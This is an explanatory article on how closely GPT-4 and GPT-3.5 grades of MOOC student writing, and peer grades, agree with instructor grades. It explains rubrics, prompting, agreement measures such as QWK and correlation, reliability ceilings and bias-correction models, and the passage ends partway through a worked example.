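# How closely GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 grades of student writing track instructor grades, compared with peer grading

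## How is written work graded when a course has thousands of students?

A massive open online course (MOOC) is a course that anyone with an internet connection can join, usually for free. Universities produce most MOOCs, and companies such as Coursera host them. An instructor who sets a written assignment in a MOOC may receive thousands of answers, far more than one person can read. Since 2012, the usual solution has been peer grading, in which students grade one another's work. Large language models (LLMs), programs that are trained on very large amounts of text and answer written instructions in writing, are now another option. To compare the two, researchers have the instructor, classmates and a model grade the same answers, then check whether the classmates' or the model's grades are closer to the instructor's. A group at the University of Arizona did this in 2024 with answers from three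 astronomy courses.

Impey, Wenger and colleagues (2024), in *Using Large Language Models for Automated Grading of Student Writing about Science*, report that the first ten years of MOOCs involved nearly 20,000 courses, 950 universities and 220 million students. The longest of the group's own courses, an introduction to astronomy with five written assignments, has enrolled 194,032 people since 2013. Only 9,655, about 5 percent, had finished it by the time of the paper, so the grading load is much smaller than enrolment suggests.

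The remaining work is still too much for one person to grade. *Peer and Self Assessment in Massive Online Classes* (Kulkarni, Koh and colleagues, 2013) provides figures for a rough estimate. In the autumn 2012 run of an online design class, 2,788 students submitted the first assignment and 773 submitted the fifth, with 7,558 submissions across all five. On the median assignment, students completed three quarters of their assessments in less than about 13 minutes each. If one person spent ten minutes on each submission, the first assignment would take about 465 hours, or nearly twelve working weeks, and all five would take about 1,260 hours. Students needed their grades four days after each deadline because every assignment built on the previous one.

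Software can grade a multiple-choice quiz instantly for any number of students, and MOOCs, including the Arizona courses, rely heavily on such quizzes. But a quiz works only when the instructor can specify the correct answer and some wrong ones in advance. One assignment in the group's course on the history and philosophy of astronomy asks students to explain why, according to Enlightenment philosophy, liberty and personal rights might be connected with the pursuit of science. This question has many good answers, and the instructor is looking for the argument. Writing also requires students to find, organise and support an answer rather than just recognise one. Impey and colleagues also cite earlier research in which writing assignments improved students' reasoning and helped keep them in the course.

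### Peer grading, step by step

The design class that Kulkarni and colleagues describe was the first large online class to use peer grading. Every student who submits work also grades, so the number of graders grows with the class. At ten minutes each, five assessments take each student under an hour, whatever the size of the class. Students first practised on submissions that staff had already graded, and moved on when their grade came close to the staff grade or after five attempts. By June 2013, the instructors of 79 Coursera courses had adopted the technique. Class Central, a search and review site for online courses, later reported in *39% of Coursera Courses Have Peer Reviews* that 2,704 of Coursera's 6,939 active courses used it.

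Impey and colleagues describe a plainer procedure for their astronomy courses:

1. The student writes an answer, with the grading criteria in view, and submits it.
2. Only then can the student see classmates' answers. The student grades three or four of them with a rubric, which is the instructor's list of criteria with the points that each one earns. A student who skips this duty loses 20 percent of the grade for the assignment.
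3. Three or four classmates, whom the system picks at random, grade the student's own answer in the same way, without learning whose it is.
4. Coursera takes the median of their scores, and that is the student's grade.

Class Central describes a stricter second step, in which students see no score until they have graded enough classmates. Either way, the platform pressures reluctant students into grading, and some of them do it badly. Class Central's *The Problems of Peer Assessments at Scale* describes learners who score submissions without looking at them, give full points to anything that resembles an attempt, or give zero because they disagree with the opinion in an essay.

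Using the median protects against such graders. For example, four classmates might grade an answer worth 9 points. Three read it and give it 6, 7 and 7, while the fourth enters 0 without reading it. The mean is 5, but the median, midway between the middle two scores, is 6.5. If the fourth grader had read the answer and given it a 6, the median and mean would both have been 6.5. The careless zero therefore lowers the mean by 1.5 points but does not change the median.

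With so few graders, a couple of bad scores can still distort the median. If two graders give a zero and two give a seven, the median is 3.5. Class Central notes that when reviewers are scarce, one person's score may decide the grade. The median also doesn't correct errors that most graders share. If three out of four are too generous, the median will be too high.

Coursera takes the median peer score for each part of an assignment and then adds the medians, according to an outside help page, Equity and Help's *Getting and viewing grades for peer reviewed assignments in Coursera*. The rival platform edX does the same. In the worked example in edX's *How are peer assessment scores calculated*, three peers grade a response for ideas and content, each out of 10, and for grammar, out of 5. The first peer gives 10 for ideas, 7 for content and 4 for grammar, a total of 21 out of 25. The second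 gives 7, 9 and 4, a total of 20, and the third gives 8, 8 and 5, a total of 21. The medians are 8 for ideas, 8 for content and 4 for grammar, which add up to 20.

The student gets 20, the sum of the three medians, although two of the three peers gave totals of 21. The gap is small here, but it shows that a peer grade can differ from the total a typical grader intended.

### Rubric and model answer

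Peer grading depends on the rubric because the graders are beginners in the subject. *Grading Massive Open Online Courses Using Large Language Models* (Golchin, Garuda and colleagues, 2024), a second paper from the Arizona group, includes the full rubric for a three-part question about telescopes. Students must name at least one advantage of large telescopes, explain why astronomers want telescopes in space despite the expense of putting them there, and give at least two wavelength regions other than visible light that are useful in astronomy.

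Each part earns up to 3 points, for 9 in total. A correct answer that is clearly expressed, with supporting facts and relevant examples, gets 3. A correct answer with a poor explanation gets 2, as does an answer to the third part that gives only one wavelength region. A wrong answer gets 0, and the rubric has no 1-point level. For each part, the grader has to judge whether the answer is right and whether the explanation is good enough. The only astronomy in the rubric for this question is the number of wavelength regions.

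The astronomy is in the model answer, which is the instructor's ideal response. For the telescope question, it is roughly as follows. Large telescopes collect more light, so astronomers can see fainter and more distant objects, and they generally resolve finer detail. A telescope in space avoids atmospheric blurring and light pollution, and it can detect wavelengths that never reach the surface. The regions of the electromagnetic spectrum include radio, microwave, infrared, ultraviolet, X-ray and gamma ray.

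Other questions require more judgment from the grader. In the history and philosophy course, an answer is worth 4 points: 1 for stating which of the set questions the student chose, and up to 3 for the response itself. A response earns all 3 if it is thorough, thoughtful and tied to the course material. Graders are much more likely to disagree about whether an answer is thoughtful than about whether infrared is on the list. Impey and colleagues wrote their rubrics with non-experts in mind and used short scales for qualities such as clarity and organisation, hoping to make scores more consistent.

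### Essay scoring before language models

Machine grading of writing is much older than MOOCs. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring*, trace it to Project Essay Grade, a 1966 system that used linear regression to predict a human rater's score from surface features such as word count, sentence length and punctuation. Later systems such as e-rater and IntelliMetric added many more features of language and syntax and replaced the simple regression with machine learning. More recently, researchers took language models such as BERT, which represent words in context, and trained them further on scored essays. All these systems needed essays that people had already graded. They tended to do well on the kinds of essay they were trained on and often did poorly on others, so an instructor with a new question had to collect new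 grades before the software was useful.

Class Central's *A Look at Coursera’s In-Course Data-Driven Features* reported around 2020 that Coursera planned to train models on submissions that people had passed or failed. The company expected the models to handle 48 percent of the 1.9 million written submissions it received each year. The later system described in Coursera's *AI Grading in Peer Reviews* uses the instructor's rubric.

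Large language models made that change possible. They need no training on graded answers to the question at hand, so an instructor can describe the task in ordinary English and get a grade back. OpenAI released ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5, in November 2022 and the stronger GPT-4 in March 2023. Both models are old now, but much of the research on grading uses them. Of the 65 studies that Li and colleagues collected, 32 used GPT-4 and 22 used GPT-3.5, with some using both. The Arizona group used versions of the two models from June 2023.

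### What goes into the model and what comes out

The text that a user gives to a language model is called the prompt. Golchin and colleagues began theirs by telling the model to act as a fair and knowledgeable instructor, grade step by step and explain any lost points. They then gave it the question, a reference answer marked 9 out of 9, and one student's answer. In a second version they added the instructor's rubric, and in a third, a rubric that GPT-4 had written. They sent each student answer separately so that no other answer could affect its grade.

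None of these prompts contains examples of student work with the grades it received. Researchers call such a prompt zero-shot, and a prompt with a handful of graded examples few-shot. (The model answer comes close to being an example, since it stands there with a perfect score attached, but it gives the model no idea of what a 5 looks like.)

The model returns a grade and a written explanation. GPT-4 gave one student's answer to the telescope question 7 out of 9 when the prompt included the model answer but no rubric. It took off 2 points because the student had not directly stated an advantage of large telescopes and had given no specific examples of wavelength regions. The second reason is wrong, because the answer printed by Golchin and colleagues opens by naming gamma rays, X-rays, infrared and radio waves. With the rubric in the prompt, GPT-4 graded the same answer criterion by criterion,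 awarding 2, 3 and 1 points. It repeated the mistake about wavelengths, and the rubric has no 1-point score. A fluent, specific explanation can therefore be based on a misreading, though one example cannot show how common such mistakes are.

Researchers normally use the phrase "step by step" to make a model reason before it answers, a technique known as chain-of-thought prompting. Golchin and colleagues instead had the models give the grade first and the reasons after it. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produce text in order, with each piece depending on what came before, so reasons that follow a grade cannot have helped to determine it. The researchers say they wanted the explanations as feedback for students and did not expect them to make the grades more accurate.

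The last ingredient is a setting called temperature, which controls how random the reply is. A language model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the software picks one. Suppose that, where the grade belongs, the probabilities are 50 percent for a 6, 40 percent for a 7 and 10 percent for an 8. At a temperature of 1, the software picks according to these probabilities, so the same answer could get a 6 on one run and an 8 on the next. At any other temperature T above zero, it first raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. At T = 0.5, the probabilities become about 60, 38 and 2 percent. As T approaches zero, the probability of a 6 approaches 100 percent. Golchin and colleagues set the temperature to zero, which makes the grades close to repeatable but not necessarily correct, because a model that gives a wrong grade a slightly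 higher probability than the right one will then produce the wrong grade nearly every time.

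## How is agreement between two sets of grades measured?

Two graders can differ in several ways at once. One may be more generous than the other, use a narrower range of grades, or rank the essays differently. Every common measure of agreement captures some of these differences and misses others, so a grader can score well on one measure and badly on another.

A small invented example shows how. An instructor grades five essays out of 6, and three other graders mark the same essays.

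| | Essay 1 | Essay 2 | Essay 3 | Essay 4 | Essay 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructor | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Grader A | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Grader B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Grader C | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Grader A ranks the essays in the same order as the instructor but gives each one a point more. Grader B gives every essay a 3. Grader C ranks them in the reverse of the instructor's order.

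### Bias and the size of the errors

Bias is the average signed difference between a grader's grades and the instructor's, with positive values meaning that the grader is more lenient. Grader A has a bias of +1. Graders B and C both have a bias of 0 because their errors cancel. Grader C, for example, gives the weakest essay 4 points too many and the strongest 4 points too few. Equal averages therefore do not show agreement. Grader C matches the instructor's mean and spread, but its grades for individual students are the least accurate of the three.

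The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the difference between the two grades, so grades that are too high and too low don't cancel out. It is 1 for Grader A, 1.2 for Grader B and 2.4 for Grader C. The root-mean-square error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared difference, which gives large errors more weight. A grader who is 1 point off on all five essays has an MAE and an RMSE of 1. A grader who is right on four and 5 points off on the fifth also has an MAE of 1, but an RMSE of 2.24.

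Neither measure shows what kind of error the grader makes. Graders A and B have similar MAEs, but subtracting one point from each of Grader A's grades would make them perfect, while no constant adjustment would do the same for Grader B's. Both measures are also in points, so they mean little without the length of the scale. A one-point error is much more serious on a 6-point scale than on a 100-point scale.

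*Quantifying marker agreement* (Bramley, 2007), a guide for examination boards, recommends reporting how the differences are distributed. In one example, a marker averages 0.8 marks below the senior examiner on a 15-mark question, and the differences have a standard deviation of 2.39. If they follow a normal distribution, about 95 percent of this marker's grades fall between 6 marks below the senior examiner's and 4 above. Bramley also plots each difference against the senior examiner's mark. For Grader B, the plot would slope steadily down, from +2 on the weakest essay to −2 on the strongest. This is an extreme case of compression, in which a grader keeps grades near the middle. Researchers still find compression in the models of 2026.

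### Exact and adjacent agreement

Exact agreement is the share of essays that get the same grade from both graders. Adjacent agreement is the share on which the grades differ by no more than one point, or another distance the researcher chooses. Both are easy to explain but can mislead. Grader A has an exact agreement of 0 percent, below the 20 percent that Graders B and C get by giving the middle essay a 3. Grader A's adjacent agreement is 100 percent, which doesn't show that Grader A gives every essay an extra point.

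Adjacent agreement is easy to reach on a short scale. Two people who pick at random from four grades will be within one point of each other 62.5 percent of the time. A one-point gap can also decide whether a student passes. *A Review of the Literature on Marking Reliability* (Meadows and Billington, 2005) mentions a six-point scale on which a 3 fails and a 4 passes.

### Correlation

The Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of grades follow a straight line. For each essay, one subtracts each grader's mean from that grader's grade and multiplies the two differences. The correlation is the average of these products divided by the product of the two standard deviations. It ranges from −1 to 1. Grader A's correlation is 1 and Grader C's is −1. Grader B's is undefined because B's grades never vary, so their standard deviation is 0 and the formula divides by zero.

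The Spearman correlation is the Pearson correlation calculated on ranks instead of grades. A grader who gave the five essays 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6 would have a Spearman correlation of 1 and a Pearson correlation of 0.99, because the order is right but the grades don't quite fall on a straight line. The Spearman correlation becomes less reliable when many essays share a grade, as they will with a rubric that allows only 0, 2 or 3 points per part.

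Neither correlation changes when a grader adds a point to every grade or doubles them all, because the calculation removes each grader's mean and spread. For this reason, Yannakoudakis and Cummins (2015) argue in *Evaluating the performance of Automated Text Scoring systems* that correlation is the wrong main measure for automated grading, where the grade itself has to be right as well as the ranking. Correlation is still common, and 22 of the 65 studies of language models that Li and colleagues collected reported a correlation but no QWK. Grades can also correlate highly and still contain sizeable errors. In Bramley's example of a 20-mark essay, the correlation is 0.90, although several grades differ from the senior examiner's by 3 or more marks.

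### Quadratic weighted kappa

Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) is the standard measure in research on automated essay scoring. It compares the disagreement between two graders with the disagreement that would arise by chance if each kept their own mix of grades but handed them out to the essays at random. *DSBench* (2024), a set of data-science problems for AI systems, gives the formula for an essay-scoring task:

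QWK = 1 − [Σ w(i,j) × O(i,j)] / [Σ w(i,j) × E(i,j)], with w(i,j) = (i − j)² / (N − 1)²

Here O(i,j) is the number of essays to which one grader gave grade i and the other gave grade j, E(i,j) is the number expected by chance, and N is the number of possible grades. The weight w is proportional to the square of the difference between the two grades, so a 2-point disagreement counts four times as much as a 1-point disagreement. The division by (N − 1)² cancels because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator.

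Grader A is one point off on each of five essays, so the observed squared gaps add up to 5. The chance figure comes from pairing each of the instructor's five grades with each of Grader A's. The average squared gap over these 25 pairs is 5, which makes 25 for five essays. QWK is therefore 1 − 5/25, or 0.8. For Grader B, the observed and chance figures are both 10, so QWK is 0. For Grader C, the observed figure is 40 and the chance figure is 20, so QWK is −1. These values match intuition better than any earlier measure does.

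A second formula makes it easier to see what lowers QWK. Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, uses a close approximation, in which r is the Pearson correlation, s₁ and s₂ are the two standard deviations, and m₁ and m₂ are the two means:

QWK ≈ r × 2s₁s₂ / [s₁² + s₂² + (m₁ − m₂)²]

The score falls when a grader puts the essays in a different order from the instructor, spreads the grades differently or gives a different average, but it doesn't show which of these happened. For example, a fourth hypothetical grader might give the essays 2, 2.5, 3, 3.5 and 4. These grades have no bias and correlate perfectly with the instructor's, but they have only half the spread, and the formula gives 0.8, the same as for Grader A. Both graders would give the weakest essay one point more than the instructor did, but Grader A would give the strongest essay one point more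 and the fourth grader would give it one point less.

Researchers often describe the values in words. Li and colleagues, for example, call 0.41 to 0.60 moderate agreement, 0.61 to 0.80 good, and anything higher very good. *Evaluating Quadratic Weighted Kappa as the Standard Performance Metric*, by Doewes, Kurdhi and Saxena, cites a threshold of 0.70 for using automated scores alongside human ones, a threshold that Grader A meets despite being wrong about every essay.

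QWK also depends on how widely the essays' grades are spread. In an example from Doewes and colleagues, two raters give three essays 1, 2, 3 and 2, 1, 3, for a QWK of 0.50. If both raters give the third essay a 4 instead of a 3, QWK rises to nearly 0.8, although their disagreements are unchanged. Those disagreements count for less because the grades are more spread out. The reverse happens when nearly every essay gets the same grade. In another example, two raters give almost all of 1,000 essays a 9 and differ on four. They agree on 99.6 percent of the essays (the paper prints 99.8), but QWK is only about 0.49. This matters for MOOCs because a class in which most students earn close to full marks can produce a low QWK even if the grader rarely errs.

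The squared penalty may not suit the rubric either, as *Beyond Holistic Scores* (2026) points out. Because the Arizona telescope rubric has no 1-point level, confusing its two lowest levels is penalized four times as heavily as confusing its two highest. *Quadratic Weighted Kappa Is Not Enough for Evaluating Automated Essay Scoring Models* (Albatarni and Elsayed, 2026) recommends variants of Gwet's AC2, a coefficient that estimates chance agreement differently. *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025) simply reports adjacent agreement alongside QWK, because its grades cluster around their mean.

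### Intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in all the grades that comes from real differences between essays rather than from the graders. It has several versions. The consistency version ignores a constant difference in generosity and gives Grader A a 1, while the absolute-agreement version counts that difference as error and gives 0.83. Readers therefore need to know which version a paper used to interpret the intraclass correlation it reports.

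The table below uses the consistency version.

| Measure | Grader A | Grader B | Grader C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| MAE | 1 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| RMSE | 1 | 1.41 | 2.83 |
| Exact agreement | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| Adjacent agreement | 100% | 60% | 20% |
| Pearson and Spearman correlation | 1 | undefined | −1 |
| QWK | 0.8 | 0 | −1 |
| Intraclass correlation | 1 | 0 | −1 |

Bias together with MAE and QWK separates all three graders, and a reader who has only one of these numbers should be wary.

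### "No significant difference" does not mean "the same"

Many studies compare two graders' average grades with a significance test. The test produces a p-value, which is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the true averages were equal. By convention, researchers call a difference significant when the p-value is below 0.05. A higher p-value means that the data are compatible with equal averages, but they may be just as compatible with a large difference.

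The inference fails badly for Grader C, who ranks the essays in reverse order. The difference in averages is still zero, so the p-value is 1, the highest possible.

With a small sample, a paired t-test can miss a real bias. For example, a grader might be half a point too generous on average, with individual differences that have a standard deviation of 1.2 points. With ten essays, the p-value is about 0.22, which is not significant, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the bias runs from −0.4 to 1.4 points, so the grader could be slightly harsh or very lenient. With 100 essays and the same average and spread, the p-value is below 0.001 and the interval runs from about 0.3 to 0.7. The non-significant result with ten essays therefore doesn't prove that the two sets of grades are equal on average.

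An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the claim that two graders agree. Before looking at the data, the researcher chooses a margin, the largest bias that would do no real harm. The test assumes that the true bias is at least that large, in one direction or the other, unless the data rule out both possibilities. In practice, the researcher checks whether the whole 90 percent confidence interval lies inside the margin. With a margin of one point, the ten essays fail because their interval runs from −0.2 to 1.2, while the 100 essays pass because theirs runs from 0.3 to 0.7. The grader in the larger sample has a real but small bias, so that grader is both significantly more generous than the instructor and equivalent to within a point.

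The choice of margin is debatable, and a wide one makes equivalence easy to show. A more basic problem is that the test still compares only averages. If Grader C reversed the order of 500 essays in the same pattern, the 90 percent interval for the bias would be roughly −0.2 to 0.2, well inside the margin. To show that two graders are interchangeable, a researcher has to limit the errors on individual essays, for example by requiring that the whole confidence interval for the MAE lie below half a point. This distinction matters for the Arizona group's comparison because the group published p-values for it.

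### How good a standard is one instructor?

All these measures treat the instructor's grade as correct, although another instructor might have given a different one. Meadows and Billington describe two British studies of how closely markers agree. Dracup (1997) compared the first and second markers of psychology degree work and found correlations between 0.47 and 0.93 on compulsory units. On some optional units, which had fewer students, the two sets of marks had no significant correlation. Laming (1990) analysed two years of a university examination that pairs of markers had graded blind. The correlations ran from 0.47 to 0.72 in one year and from 0.13 to 0.37 in the other. *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026) uses Laming's work as a benchmark for language models but quotes only the year with the higher correlations, which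 makes human markers look more consistent than he found them.

How closely examiners agree depends heavily on the subject. Studies of physics and electronic engineering examinations in the 1970s usually found correlations of 0.9 or more, and school mathematics papers came close to 1. Correlations for essays were almost always lower. *Double Marking Revisited* (Brooks, 2004) describes an experiment in which 14 experienced psychology examiners graded the same six scripts. One examiner gave an essay 85, an excellent first-class mark, and another gave it 50. Examiners can disagree even on factual material marked on a short scale. When six examiners marked 44 biology essays from 0 to 6, they all gave the same mark to just one essay, and 12 essays got a 0 from one examiner and a 3 from another.

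Markers also grade the same work differently at different times. In a Californian study that Meadows and Billington cite, readers graded two essays on a six-point scale and unknowingly graded them again a year later. The grades were identical in 20 percent of cases and within one point in 58 percent.

More recently, Uto calculated the QWK between pairs of human raters for two collections of essays that researchers use to test scoring software. In ASAP, which has eight essay tasks, the QWK ranged from 0.63 to 0.85 and averaged 0.75. In ELLIPSE, which contains essays by learners of English, it averaged only 0.50, although all the raters were trained.

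A grade for a whole degree is more reliable than these numbers suggest, because marking errors partly cancel out over many pieces of work. When Dracup averaged the marks across all units, the correlation between first and second markers was 0.93. The longest of the Arizona courses has only five written assignments, so errors have much less chance to cancel out.

### The ceiling on agreement

If the instructor's grades contain random error, even a perfect judge of quality can't match them perfectly. Classical test theory treats each grade as the true quality of the work plus an error. "True quality" means the average grade the work would get from many similar markers. The reliability of a set of grades is the share of their variance that comes from true quality.

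Suppose true quality has a variance of 7 and each instructor's errors have a variance of 3, so each instructor's grades have a variance of 10. If two instructors' errors are independent, their grades have only quality in common. Their correlation, which is also the reliability, is then 7 / (√10 × √10), or 0.7. A perfect judge's grades contain no error, so their variance is 7, and their correlation with either instructor's grades is 7 / (√7 × √10), or about 0.84. In general, the ceiling is the square root of the correlation between two instructors. It would run from 0.69 to 0.96 for Dracup's compulsory units and would be 0.36 for the worst pair of markers in Laming's data.

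The same reasoning implies a minimum RMSE. The standard deviation of an instructor's errors is the standard deviation of the grades multiplied by √(1 − reliability). In the five-essay example, the instructor's grades have a standard deviation of 1.41. If their reliability were 0.7, a perfect judge grading a large number of such essays would still have an RMSE of about 0.77 points out of 6, entirely because of the instructor's errors.

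The calculation shows that software could agree with an instructor more closely than a second instructor does, although agreement between two humans is often treated as the upper limit. In the example, a second instructor reaches 0.7, and a less erratic grader could do better. Comparing a grader with the average of two instructors raises the ceiling to 0.91, because some of the instructors' errors cancel. On the QWK scale, Uto estimates the ceilings at 0.93 for ASAP and 0.82 for ELLIPSE, far above the agreement between single raters. On one ASAP task, a model that Uto trained on graded essays reached 0.80, compared with 0.72 between the two human raters and a ceiling of 0.92.

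The formula for the ceiling holds only if the instructors' errors are independent. If both instructors overrate long answers, their grades correlate more strongly for a reason unrelated to quality, and the true ceiling for a fair grader is lower than the calculated one. But a grader who learns one instructor's preferences can exceed the ceiling by copying that instructor's errors as well as their judgment. Including the instructor's model answer in a prompt might encourage some of this copying. With grades from only one instructor, a researcher can't calculate the ceiling or tell whether a grader who agrees more closely with the instructor is judging the writing better or just imitating the instructor.

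## How closely do peer grades track instructor grades?

The Arizona group compared peer grades with instructor grades in its introductory astronomy course well before it tried language models. *Insights about large-scale online peer assessment* (Formanek, Wenger and colleagues, 2017) covers the March to May 2015 session. A poster on the same project, *Peer Grading in Astronomy Massive Open Online Course* (Formanek, Wenger and colleagues), describes the design. About 25,400 people registered, 14,900 opened at least one part of the course, and 1,332 took part in peer grading. The researchers drew 300 essays at random from the second assignment. A group of trained undergraduates regraded them, and so did a group made up of an instructor and graduate teaching assistants.

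According to Impey and colleagues, peers gave the essays a mean grade of 3.39 out of 4, slightly below the instructors' mean, with a standard deviation of 0.78. Median peer grades and median instructor grades had a correlation of 0.49. Instructors were the most reliable graders and peers the least, with the trained undergraduates in between. *Scaling Success* (Paul, Mantravadi and colleagues, 2025), a review of 122 studies of peer grading, put the agreement among peers at 0.32.

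So the peers were about right on average but often wrong about individual essays. A correlation of 0.49 means that a straight line through the peer grades accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the instructors' grades (0.49² = 0.24). Bunching at the top of the scale probably explains part of this, since most students in the astronomy courses get full marks. In the earlier example of two instructors whose grades had a correlation of 0.7, cutting the variance of true quality from 7 to 2 would lower the correlation to 0.4, with no change in the instructors' errors.

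### Maps and web designs

Luo, Robinson and Park, in *Peer Grading in a MOOC*, found that peer grades tracked instructor grades more closely in a 2013 Coursera course on mapping. Students designed a map that told a story, and classmates scored it out of 12 points for clarity, persuasiveness, cartography and looks. The study covers 1,825 maps with five peer scores each, but the instructor graded only a random sample of 93. On those 93, the instructor's grades had a correlation of 0.62 with Coursera's median-based grades and 0.66 with the mean of the five peer scores. Students also graded their own maps, and those grades had a correlation of 0.34 with the instructor's.

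The peers graded more generously than the instructor, averaging 9.19 against 8.68. Part of that gap arose because the instructor graded a few months after the course, when two of the maps were no longer online. The instructor had to give both a 0, although all five peers had scored them highly. If the peer grade for each was 10, leaving out the two maps would cut the gap from 0.51 to about 0.31 points, and the correlation would almost certainly rise. The researchers also dropped 919 maps, a third of the total, because they lacked a full set of five scores. This probably makes peer grading look better than it was, since grades based on fewer scores are less dependable.

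A single peer's score had a reliability (intraclass correlation) of 0.26. Averaging the scores of two peers raised it to 0.39, three to 0.51, four to 0.58 and five to 0.64. Grades with a reliability of 0.64 cannot be expected to correlate above 0.80 (the square root of 0.64) with any other measure, and the instructor's own errors lower that limit further. If the instructor's reliability were 0.69, which is plausible for this kind of work, the limit would be √(0.64 × 0.69), or 0.66, the same correlation Luo and colleagues found for the mean peer grade. Their results therefore fit the explanation that students look for the same qualities as the instructor but judge them inconsistently, though confirming this would require grades from a second instructor.

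Agreement was higher still in the design class, where students had practised on staff-graded work. Kulkarni and colleagues had staff grade 99 submissions over two runs of the course and mixed them in with the others students had to assess, so that they received a median of 160 peer grades each. The researchers then drew five of those grades at random for each submission, compared their median with the staff grade, and repeated this 1,000 times. The correlation was 0.73. In the first run, 34 percent of the medians came within 5 percent of the staff grade and 57 percent within 10 percent. In the second run, the figures were 43 and 66 percent.

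(The paper also gives 3 percent as the average absolute difference between peer and staff grades. That can't be right. Even in the second run, more than a third of the medians were off by over 10 percent, which alone puts the average above 3.4. The 3 percent may be the bias instead.)

With so many grades per submission, Kulkarni and colleagues could also simulate larger and smaller groups of graders.

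| Graders per submission | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 5% of staff grade | 26% | 34% | 37% | 39% | 40% | 41% |
| Within 10% of staff grade | 41% | 57% | 60% | 62% | 63% | 64% |

Peer grades track staff grades much better with three graders than with one, but improve little after five. Even with 101 graders, only about 68 percent of the medians would fall within 10 percent of the staff grade. Individual carelessness almost averages out with that many graders, so the remaining disagreement must be between the crowd as a whole and the staff member. The crowd isn't necessarily at fault, because staff grades vary too. In a third run, three staff members graded each of 50 submissions, and all three came within 10 percent of the assigned grade on only 42 percent of them.

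Not every MOOC has produced figures like these. In a seven-week composition course, students gave significantly higher grades than the instructors did.

### Why the results differ

Studies of ordinary classes give similar averages. Luo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Falchikov and Goldfinch (2000) of studies from 1959 to 1999, which found a correlation of 0.69 between students' and teachers' marks. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2016), in *Peer assessment in the digital age*, pooled studies since 1999 and found a correlation of 0.63. Results from single studies can differ widely from these averages. Luo and colleagues mention one in secondary schools with correlations above 0.9 and several others where agreement was poor.

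Based on this literature, *Peer assessment enhances student learning* (2014) reports a consensus that peer grades are comparable to instructor grades. That seems too strong, since peer grades can have a correlation of 0.63 with instructor grades and still be lenient and include large individual errors.

Li, Xiong and colleagues also looked for conditions under which peers and teachers agree more. Agreement was higher on paper than on computers, in graduate courses than in lower ones, when participation was voluntary, when graders were not anonymous, and when students had helped write the criteria. Coursera's system for MOOCs lacks nearly all of these conditions, but it does match graders to work at random, which was also associated with higher agreement. These findings come from comparing studies that differ in many ways at once, so changing one condition in a given course might not affect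 agreement.

How well peers grade depends on the rubric and on how much of the subject they need to know. In the mapping course, peers agreed least about the quality of the cartography, the criterion that relies most on what the course taught. After the first run, Kulkarni and colleagues made the wording of their rubrics clearer and added a separate level for missing work, and the mean error fell from 12.4 to 9.9 percent. Other things also changed between the runs, so the new rubrics may not account for all of the improvement.

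There is some experimental evidence that training makes peer grades more accurate. Kulkarni and colleagues randomly divided 756 students into two groups and told one group whether their previous grading had been too high, too low or about right. The error of the median grade was then 6.8 percent in that group and 7.7 percent in the other, a small but real gain. Paul, Mantravadi and colleagues' review reports a much larger gain from one system, LearnEval, which raised the correlation with instructors from 0.19 to 0.72 by having students first grade samples with known scores and weighting their later grades accordingly. *Improving peer grading accuracy in MOOCs* (Sadehvandi, 2018) found closer agreement among students in a Kyoto University course who had engaged more with the training materials, but this may be because conscientious students both study the materials and grade carefully.

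The mean of the peer scores tracked instructor grades slightly better than the median in the mapping course, but the median did better in the design class. The median limits the effect of wild scores but discards some information from sensible graders, so it is the better choice only where wild scores are common. They were rare in the mapping course. *Optimizing Peer Grading* (Paul, Shah and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 87 studies and found that the usual recommendation is three to five graders, since requiring more than five reviews per student tends to produce rushed work.

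### Lenient, hasty and careless graders

Peer graders are not consistently more lenient than instructors, although leniency is their best-known fault. The astronomy students were slightly harsher than the instructors. In the design class, the peer median was more often below the staff grade than above it in the first run, and more often above it in the second. Paul, Mantravadi and colleagues cite a study in which peer scores, without any controls, sometimes exceeded teaching assistants' scores by as much as 50 points.

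Generosity also depends on who is grading whom. Kulkarni and colleagues found that students gave 3.6 percent more to work from their own country, although they could not see names. The graders may have understood designs for familiar places better. In *Tuned Models of Peer Assessment in MOOCs*, Piech, Do and colleagues (2013) studied 63,199 peer grades from two runs of the same class and found that the weakest students noticeably inflated the grades of the best submissions, while the best students graded the worst submissions harshly.

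Piech and colleagues also had data on how long each student spent grading. The quickest graders were erratic and slightly generous. For most assignments, students who spent around 20 minutes were the most accurate. Those who took much longer were less accurate, perhaps because they were struggling to understand the work.

A student who gives full marks without looking will give them even to an empty file. Suppose four classmates grade an empty file independently, and those who look at it give it 0. The median grade will be full marks only if at least three of the four don't look. That happens about 4 times in 1,000 if one student in ten grades without looking, and about 84 times in 1,000 if three in ten do.

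### Correcting for a grader's bias

If some classmates are habitually generous and others strict, it should be possible to estimate each person's habit and subtract it. Piech and colleagues built a statistical model to do so. It treats every peer grade as a sum:

peer grade = true score + grader's bias + random error

The true scores follow a normal distribution around the class mean, and the biases follow one around zero. The size of the random error varies from grader to grader, and a grader with small errors is called reliable. Only the left-hand side is known. To work out a grader's bias one needs the true scores, and to work out the true scores one needs the biases, so the calculation has to go back and forth. A simplified version with invented numbers, in which all graders are equally reliable, runs as follows:

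1. Start with a rough guess at each submission's true score, such as the average of its peer grades.
2. Compare each grader's grades with those guesses. Say one student's four grades are 8 points too high on average. Some of that could be chance, so the model puts only part of it down to bias. If biases have a standard deviation of 5 points and random errors one of 10, the estimate is half the gap, or +4.
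3. Subtract the estimated biases. A submission has grades of 70, 80, 82 and 94. The first grader's bias is −4, the last one's is +4 and the others have none, so the adjusted grades are 74, 80, 82 and 90.
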